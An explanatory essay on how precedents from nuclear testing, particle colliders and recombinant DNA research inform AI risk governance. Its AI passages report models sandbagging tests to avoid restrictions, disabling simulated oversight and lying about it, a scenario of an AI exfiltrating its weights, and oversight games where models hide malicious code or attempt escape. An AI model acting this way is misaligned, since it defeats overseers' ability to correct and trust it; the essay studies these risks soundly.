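# Precedents from other dual-use technologies for governing AI risk

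## Dual use, speculative catastrophe and precedent

A dual-use technology is knowledge or equipment that serves beneficial ends but can also cause serious harm, by misuse or by accident. Nuclear fission, for example, is used in both power plants and bombs, and the methods biologists use to study a virus can also make it more dangerous. Since the 1940s, scientists and governments in several fields have had to decide what to do about possible disasters that no one had ever seen, such as a runaway nuclear reaction, an engineered microbe loose outside the laboratory, or a harmful organism brought back from Mars. Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses the same problem, and people on every side of the AI debate cite these older cases. They tend to blur some distinctions that a reader needs in order to judge whether the comparisons are sound.

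### Two senses of dual use

Dual-use technology is very old, since medieval bowmen hunted with the weapon they carried to war, but the term is newer. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) traces it to 1993, when it referred to products with legitimate applications that also went into weapons of mass destruction. By 2004 the US National Research Council was defining dual use, in the vocabulary of arms control, as civilian technology with military applications. Governments usually regulate dual use in this civil-military sense through export controls, listing the sensitive goods and deciding who abroad may buy them.

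Another sense of "dual use", which contrasts benign with malign uses, emerged after 2001, when researchers in Australia inadvertently made a mousepox virus with 100% lethality. In *Limits of Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania dates this sense from that experiment. People worried about a research result and who might use it. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes a shift of concern from technologies to research, with a 2004 National Research Council report on biotechnology and terrorism as the main illustration.

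The distinction between civil and military uses is separate from the distinction between benign and malign ones. A highly lethal poxvirus has obvious malign uses, for instance to an apocalyptic cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, but its military use is doubtful because no army could control it after release. A drug that treats soldiers for post-traumatic stress is military and benign. The difference has practical consequences. For example, the Pennsylvania letter notes that National Academies reports in 2004 and 2017 rejected export controls as a way to manage risky research in the life sciences. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens also object that people treat a descriptive label like "military" as a moral verdict. One of their examples is a quantum brain scanner that checks service personnel for blast injuries.

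For catastrophes the benign-malign sense is the useful one, with the proviso that serious harm does not require malice.

### Accident, misuse and misalignment

Harm from a technology can come from an accident, such as a failed valve or a pathogen leaking through a torn glove, or from misuse, in which someone intends the harm. For AI, safety researchers add misalignment, in which the system itself acts against the intentions of the people who build or run it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans for AI that matches nearly all skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They sort risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary, which is the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment, and no one in mistakes, their word for accidents. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as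 well for these mistakes as it does for human error.

Engineers can rely on tests of a bridge because it behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes AI models that behave differently when tested. Some scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. In another experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The researchers designed these situations to elicit the behaviour, so the results show that it can occur but give little indication of how often it would in ordinary use. The history of reactors and microbes still has no exact parallel to it. Although microbes can spread and evolve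 beyond anyone's control, they do not recognise when they are being inspected.

Real cases may involve more than one route. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. A defence against one risk can also increase another. A perfectly obedient system would also obey a terrorist, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think some techniques could in principle avoid this.

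A few harms fit none of these headings. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the example that AI could affect the stability of nuclear deterrence, where every party might behave as intended and the outcome still be worse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems circumvent human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI until nobody can follow them well enough to intervene.

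### What makes a catastrophe speculative

A speculative catastrophe is an extremely severe event that nobody has ever observed, though somebody has described how it could happen. Insurers and regulators therefore can't estimate its probability from past frequencies, as they do for most dangers.

The definition excludes large asteroid impacts. They are very rare and would be as severe as anything on the list, but astronomers can estimate their rate from the craters of past impacts and from telescope counts of the objects that might cause the next one. The definition also excludes the escape of a known virus from a laboratory, because this has already happened. In 2004 the SARS virus infected researchers at an institute in Beijing and spread to people outside, one of whom died. A virus that scientists have deliberately made more transmissible is harder to classify. Laboratory escapes are on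 record, but a pandemic from such a strain is not. Any estimate of the risk therefore multiplies the probability of an escape, for which there is some data, by the probability that the escape would cause a pandemic, for which there is hardly any.

Grey goo, an imagined swarm of self-copying nanomachines that consumes the living world, meets all three criteria. The definition only distinguishes dangers by whether they have a statistical record, not by how likely they are. Arguments about dangers without a record have to rest on the mechanism that would cause the harm.

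Experts have described several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of Chinese and foreign experts, lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities, but acknowledges that the conditions that could trigger such catastrophes remain poorly understood. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem. A recurring fear about misuse is that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, and several companies added safeguards to models they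 released in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel that the General Assembly established, adds the danger that a few firms or countries could use concentrated AI capability for authoritarian ends. When the United Nations (2026) released that report, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two reports are not wholly independent sources.

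Experiments on disabled oversight show that parts of these stories have already happened, but the catastrophe remains speculative because it has not occurred as a whole.

### Precedent as evidence and precedent as model

When there is no record of how often a danger occurs, people turn to precedents, earlier cases that resemble the present one. They treat precedents as evidence of how likely the danger is and, separately, as models for governing it.

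The debate over jobs uses precedent as evidence. Past automation caused real hardship for displaced workers, but strong wage gains for many followed in the longer term. Bengio and colleagues think this history suggests that work may remain plentiful even if AI advances a great deal. Some economists reply that earlier machines never outperformed people at nearly every task, and that the pattern could break if AI does. Both sides accept the history but disagree about whether the cause that produced new jobs last time will operate again, and any inference from precedent depends on that kind of question.

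A government that wants to use an earlier arrangement as a model for governing AI needs something to inspect, a manageable number of parties, and enough shared fear to keep them negotiating. These conditions matter much more than whether AI is dangerous in the same way as the earlier technology.

Nuclear technology is a useful model for governing AI, but it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. Inspectors can count and weigh fissile material, and *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, suggests that an international structure similar to the nuclear one may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that can be monitored. But the safety record of reactors does not show whether an AI system will escape its operators' control, because AI may have goals, which uranium does not, and may behave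 differently when tested. It is therefore a mistake to cite the nuclear case as evidence either that AI is as dangerous as the bomb or that people learn to live with such technologies.

Officials, companies and critics already argue from precedent. The United Nations panel compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the Internet in breadth of application, but argues that it differs in speed. The Internet took about 15 years after the Web opened it up to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. Those user thresholds differ, so a better comparison is the panel's own figure of more than a billion weekly users of conversational AI by mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues reason that safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, so they expect AI mistakes to be a smaller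 danger than misuse or misalignment. They also borrow from computer security the practice of treating an AI system as an untrusted insider. Critics who find the warnings overblown cite earlier technologies whose predicted disasters never arrived, while advocates of caution cite their own precedents, usually including asbestos.

### Precaution and expected value

Asbestos is one of the cases behind the precautionary principle. Regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time they had proof it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The principle is an attempt to define when people should act before they have proof, and its versions vary widely in strength.

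The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat. Scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 wrote the best-known strong version. It drops the restriction to serious or irreversible threats, calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* prints both versions.

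Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, gave the classic objections to the weak and strong versions of the principle. The weak version is a truism because no sensible government demands certainty before it acts, though Sunstein grants that it is useful against industries that pretend certainty is needed. Sunstein reads the strong version as requiring regulation of any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost, and calls it "literally paralyzing" because both regulation and inaction carry risks. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal, and the strong version, applied consistently, would forbid both.

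Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong precautionary principle as a rule that firms must research the risks of what they sell. Read that way, the principle need not paralyse anyone, provided firms can meet this burden. A firm selling a chemical can often do so by testing it, but it is far from clear what would meet the burden for a speculative catastrophe, since no number of uneventful years proves that an unprecedented event will not happen.

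Some philosophers make the principle exact by turning it into a decision rule, maximin, under which one compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that shows the trouble. Option A yields 7 in one state of the world and 6 in the other, and option B yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects A, because 6 beats 5. Yet if the first state has a probability of 0.99, the average yield is 6.99 for A and 14.90 for B, and choosing A looks absurd. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

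- knowledge of the probabilities is unavailable or very insecure;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

For AI, the condition about gains is the most open to dispute, because someone who expects AI to cure major diseases does not regard the forgone benefits as minor. The requirement that threats be realistic excludes grey goo only if someone can show that the mechanism would not work.

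Expected-value reasoning weighs gains and losses together by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and adding up the results. *Dual-use decision making* quotes a version for risky research from the ethicists Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid, who measure the danger of a research programme as the probability of a bad outcome times its badness. By this measure, a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, an example of Sunstein's, equals one expected death, which a regulator can weigh against the cost of prevention and the benefits lost.

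The best-known objection to comparing risks by expected loss is that very large harms dominate the calculation. A one-in-a-trillion chance of human extinction has an expected loss of 0.008 deaths if only the eight billion people now alive are counted, but 10,000 deaths if ten thousand trillion future people are included. The result then depends on a guess about the distant future and on a probability that nobody could distinguish from one a thousand times smaller. Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger threatens a harm so vast that even the faintest chance of it outweighs the contents of the victim's wallet. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold avoids the problem, but somebody then has to choose the threshold and defend it when many small risks add up.

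Speculative catastrophes expose this weakness because there is no record from which to estimate their probabilities. The sum is usable only if someone can argue, from theory or from a natural process similar to the feared one, that the probability is below a definite limit, called a risk bound.

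## Ruling out catastrophe by calculation in physics

The best-known risk bounds come from physics. Several times since the 1940s, someone has suggested that an experiment might destroy the Earth. Physicists have replied either by calculating that the feared reaction could not sustain itself or by finding places where the same process has already occurred naturally without harm. The experiments went ahead, but critics have disputed whether these arguments were strong enough, given the size of the danger.

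### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory asked whether the explosion could set the air alight. At very high temperatures, nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release energy. If that energy made neighbouring nitrogen fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

In a Los Alamos report of August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued that a nuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. They wrote it a year after the first nuclear test, so their argument may differ in detail from the one people relied on at the time. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as fast electrons gave off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the fire goes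 out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed that every collision between nuclei produced a reaction, deliberately exaggerating the danger. Even then, the losses always outweighed the gains, according to the report's abstract, which is reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but the most worrying temperatures would have required bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned.

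The report gave no numerical probability. It conceded a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the scientific leaders of the bomb project. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent says he found no way to derive this figure from the 1946 report. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the wartime analysis, about it in 2000. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it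 was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck. If he did, he thought the war effort could justify at most roughly a three-in-a-million chance of ending life on Earth.

Bethe's objection fits the physics, because the 1946 argument compares two rates of energy flow and involves no chance. The only uncertainty is whether the argument is right, and later work made an error less likely. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated that making the oceans burn would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with about twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen.

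### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that the machine strips gold atoms of their electrons and sends the nuclei around a 2.4-mile ring in opposite directions, so that their collisions recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. A letter to Scientific American asked whether the collider might create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he also mentioned another hypothetical product, the strangelet, and newspapers took up the story. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

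Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three scenarios in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They dismissed black holes because gravity between the colliding nuclei would be at most about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force. The second was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would then spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

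Strangelets took up most of the review. A strangelet would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If negatively charged, it would attract and absorb positively charged nuclei, growing perhaps until it had consumed the planet. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to pose a danger, their stable form to be negatively charged, and collisions at RHIC to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely, especially the last.

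They also argued from observation. Cosmic rays, which are mostly atomic nuclei crossing space at nearly the speed of light, have been colliding with one another and with solid bodies for billions of years, many at energies as high as RHIC's. If each such collision has a probability p of starting a catastrophe, N collisions should have started about N times p catastrophes. If none has occurred, p is unlikely to be much more than 1/N, and multiplying 1/N by the number of collisions planned at the machine bounds the risk of running it. For vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues put N at about 10⁴⁷, counting every comparable collision whose effects would have reached Earth by now. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the bound was 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

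The same method works less well for strangelets. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on the Moon's surface at energies that earlier accelerators had reached, without destroying the Moon. But a cosmic ray that hits a stationary nucleus throws the debris forward at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up in the rock. In a collider the nuclei meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. The Moon's survival therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that a strangelet made in a collider would destroy the Earth.

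Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used cosmic-ray collisions to estimate a limit on the risk from RHIC. In deep space, two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet head-on, as particles do in a collider. Slow strangelets made this way would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars. By their estimate, a star like the Sun would collect about 10¹⁶ × p of them, where p is now the chance that a single collision makes one. With 25 billion stars in a typical galaxy and 10 billion years for the strangelets to build up, about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year would blow up, much like supernovae. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years and would have noticed a new type that was half as common, so strangelets must destroy fewer than 0.0025 stars a year. Dividing 0.0025 by 2.5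 × 10¹⁶ gives an upper limit on p of 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC was due to make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which puts the annual risk below two in a billion.

This bound has loopholes too. Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet might live longer than a tenth of a microsecond, long enough to do damage on Earth, but still decay before it reached a star. Kent (2000) added others in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. For instance, strangelets in space might become harmless as they absorbed hydrogen, while strangelets on Earth met heavier nuclei and kept growing. The Moon argument also fails if only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold can make strangelets, because too few of those collisions have happened there. Kent argued that no bound comes from observation alone. Anyone who claims a risk below one in a billion needs nearly that much confidence in every assumption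 behind the claim.

Jaffe and colleagues argued that the assumptions under which the cosmic-ray bounds fail do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely, and they thought the theoretical case for safety was sufficient without the bounds. That is reasonable, but it means the reassurance came from expert confidence in a theory rather than from the published numbers.

### What counts as acceptable

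Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this does not follow from their bound, which allows a risk of two in a billion per year. At that risk, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63%.

The bound over the planned ten years is two in a hundred million. Multiplying that by the six billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that on ordinary principles of risk analysis a gamble with the same expected loss is at least as bad. Alvaro De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd" when New Scientist asked him about it.

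The 120 deaths are an upper limit, not a forecast. Kent acknowledged that the true risk may well be zero, and according to current theory it is zero. People were using the bound to reassure the public without appealing to theory, and Kent argued that it could not do that.

The Brookhaven review had the same problem, but worse. In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues said that limits as weak as one in 5,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they tightened the calculations, dropped the phrase and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC based on the original version, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

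Kent looked to radiation safety for a standard. Under British guidelines for nuclear waste, operators were to keep reducing risks until the chance of serious harm was below one in a million a year, typically for events that would kill fewer than ten people. Scaling this to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, roughly two million times stricter than the bound from supernovae. Counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²².

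Limits this strict may be unworkable, and they don't account for the experiment's benefits. Kent partly accepted the objection about benefits, but said that a laboratory relying on them should say openly that the risk is worth taking instead of calling it negligible. Others would accept any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent found this unconvincing because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify the deaths by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

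Kent's exact figures are debatable, but his procedural complaint is harder to answer. Brookhaven had not set a limit on acceptable risk before the calculations began, and physicists with a stake in the research judged afterwards whether the results were good enough.

### Survival as evidence

Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) pointed out a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Observers can only find themselves in places that have not been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers still alive would find that their own region had always survived. The Earth's long history is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

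The problem is worst for vacuum decay, because a bubble of new vacuum travels at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. The survival of other planets and stars is still good evidence about strangelets and black holes, because people on Earth could have lived to see a planet such as Mercury or Neptune turn into strange matter.

Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a way around this. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late compared with other habitable planets. If catastrophes were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before much had been destroyed. The Earth's late formation implies, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review had estimated that nature would trigger such events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators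 would, so Tegmark and Bostrom arrived at a bound of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators.

Kent disputed this correction in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objecting that if catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its next five billion years does not depend on when it formed. The formation date is informative only if the catastrophe could also spoil a region before the planet existed, and most of the listed dangers, such as asteroid impacts, could not do that. Vacuum decay probably could, since space that had decayed would stay that way, so the method may still work for the scenario where it was most needed. Kent also rejected the factor of a thousand, because on the most cautious assumptions the Brookhaven review supports only a factor of ten.

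### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, revived the black hole question in 2008. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity could become strong at the LHC's energies, and collisions might then produce microscopic black holes. In CERN's official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth, the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes.

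Speed is a problem here too, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano addressed this in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) with several arguments, each meant to hold even if the ones before it failed.

Giddings and Mangano first argued that a microscopic black hole should decay almost at once. Stephen Hawking showed that black holes should radiate their energy away, and quantum theory independently implies that anything colliding particles can create can also decay into particles. But no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect Hawking's radiation directly, so Giddings and Mangano also considered what would happen if the black holes were stable. Most would then carry electric charge, because they form from charged quarks, and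 charged objects slow down in matter. Cosmic rays would already have produced many that stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect.

That leaves black holes that are both stable and neutral, which are hard to reconcile with known physics because the process that would remove their charge relies on much the same principles as the decay that is assumed to fail. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast such a black hole would grow if trapped in the Earth. The answer depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to the familiar one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left. If it is larger, growth could be quicker, but black holes made by cosmic rays would then have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. Astronomers observe white dwarfs more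 than a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. Both results are conservative, because the calculation assumes the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a stack of careful arguments can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this possibility does to a very small probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Since A is either true or false, the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

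P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X given that A is true. By definition, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) times P(A), and the other part splits in the same way. Substituting gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error. If the reported figure were 10%, the same correction would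 hardly matter.

An error rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. They also cite hospital studies that found dosage errors in 1–2% of drug administrations. The supernova argument for RHIC has about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far higher than the two-in-a-billion risk the argument was meant to establish.

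"Probing the Improbable" sorts mistakes into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, and his theory failed because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation that mixed imperial and metric units. The paper's example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers knew how much was at stake. They worked at Los Alamos, which had issued the report on igniting the atmosphere eight years earlier.

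Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, then with 6.5 billion people alive, P(X) has to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case is one in 10,000, which they considered generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such confidence without a further argument and concluded that the 2008 assessment should not be treated as final.

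The result depends on P(X|not A), which the formula does not supply. A flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger. If someone found an arithmetic slip in the supernova argument, a strangelet would still have to meet all four Brookhaven conditions. If each condition had a one in a hundred chance of being met and the four were independent, P(X|not A) would be one in a hundred million, far below 0.15%. The conditions are not independent, since one misunderstanding of nuclear physics could affect several, but the example shows why it helps so much to have separate lines of argument. Ord and colleagues agree, and praise Giddings and Mangano for providing several.

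Some readers objected that this reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and any probability that remains, multiplied by billions of lives, would seem to rule it out. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so holding it is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, and the two expected losses cancel. The method therefore applies only to dangers for which somebody has described a mechanism, including strangelets, black holes and the main AI scenarios.

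The formula also applies to the paper that introduced it. Even with a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues were wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

### A risk bound for AI

To rule out catastrophe by calculation, as CERN did, an AI developer would need a mechanism understood precisely enough to calculate with and a large body of past cases in which that mechanism could have caused disaster and did not. CERN's physicists could use known physical laws and the long record of cosmic-ray collisions. No comparable record exists for machines more capable than people, and Tegmark and Bostrom state that their bound does not in general cover disasters that become possible only with new technology. Years of safe use of today's models are a poor substitute, because the concern is about more capable systems and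 some models already behave differently when they are being tested.

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are therefore judgments. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom), the industry's shorthand for this probability, as a best guess. It notes that some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the risk at 10–20%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is negligible. The formula from Ord and colleagues barely changes an estimate of 10%, but anyone who calls the risk negligible, say one in a billion, has to show that the argument for that number is almost certainly free of error.

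Estimates like Amodei's also raise Kent's question about how much risk is acceptable. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. RHIC's critics objected to a much smaller risk, with an upper limit of two in a hundred million.

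In 2025 Tegmark and three co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed calculating such a figure for AI. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), defines the Compton constant as the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. The paper calls the Compton story apocryphal and gives his limit as three in a hundred thousand, ten times the figure in Buck's interview. The news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives it as one in three million, about a tenth of Buck's figure.

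Their method starts from scalable oversight, the idea that a weaker but trusted AI can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get something past another. In one, the stronger model hides a malicious function in a program and the weaker one inspects the code. In another, a simulated AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. From the results they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing for chains in which each supervised model supervises the next. The estimated success rate was 9.4% in the escape game, 10.0% for hidden code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debates before a judge. Even the debate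 result is weak, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

PC Gamer reported that Tegmark's calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat, which is close to the failure rates for hidden code and escape. Neither the 90% figure nor those failure rates can serve as a Compton constant yet, because the models were playing roles the researchers had assigned, in simplified settings. Engels and colleagues say that estimating the real risk would require more realistic tests.

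They also make explicit that a risk taken repeatedly adds up, which Dar and colleagues missed. If each round of oversight fails with probability p, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one round a year, that chance falls to one half after 69 years if p is 1%, and in less than seven years if p is 10%.

Tegmark wanted companies to do the calculation themselves and agree on a common method, and told reporters that "we feel good about it" was not enough. The AI research group EleutherAI has since said it wants to model loss of control with explicit parameters that researchers can update as evidence comes in, because, according to its *a visual explainer*, people now compare the policy options by intuition. The closest AI counterpart to CERN's assessment would be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Researchers have outlined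 one for powerful models that might be misaligned, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported in October 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated such a case. It also found no documented use of scalable oversight in production at a leading AI company, so even a well-measured Compton constant of this kind would describe a safeguard that no such company is known to rely on.

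## The voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research

Physicists could dismiss strangelets because they had a well-tested theory and billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions to reason from. The biologists who were learning to splice genes in 1974 had no comparable theory or evidence. They could describe how an engineered microbe might cause disease but not how likely that was, so they asked colleagues around the world to hold off on the most worrying experiments. The meeting that followed, at the Asilomar conference centre in California, became a standard reference point. Clark (2025) recounts in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that people now ask whether each powerful new technology, including AI, is "another Asilomar moment".

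A moratorium is an agreed halt to specified work for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A ban has no built-in end, so anyone who wants to resume the work must get it repealed. A delay is one party's decision to postpone its own work, and it binds nobody else. Under a conditional stop, work continues unless a specified event, such as a failed safety test, triggers a halt. People call all of these "pauses", which makes AI companies' announcements hard to compare with what the biologists did.

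### From one laboratory to a worldwide request

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. When she mentioned the plan at a summer course, the instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and escaped bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. Pollack urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz gave it up, and that winter Berg suspended this line of work throughout the laboratory (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

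Because other laboratories carried on, Berg's laboratory gave up its lead by stopping and did not slow the field. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) took up a splicing method that Mertz had helped to invent. In March 1973 they got bacteria to copy spliced plasmids, small rings of DNA that reproduce inside bacterial cells. By October they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had done the same with frog DNA. Berg learned of the frog experiment only after it had succeeded, and was upset at losing priority.

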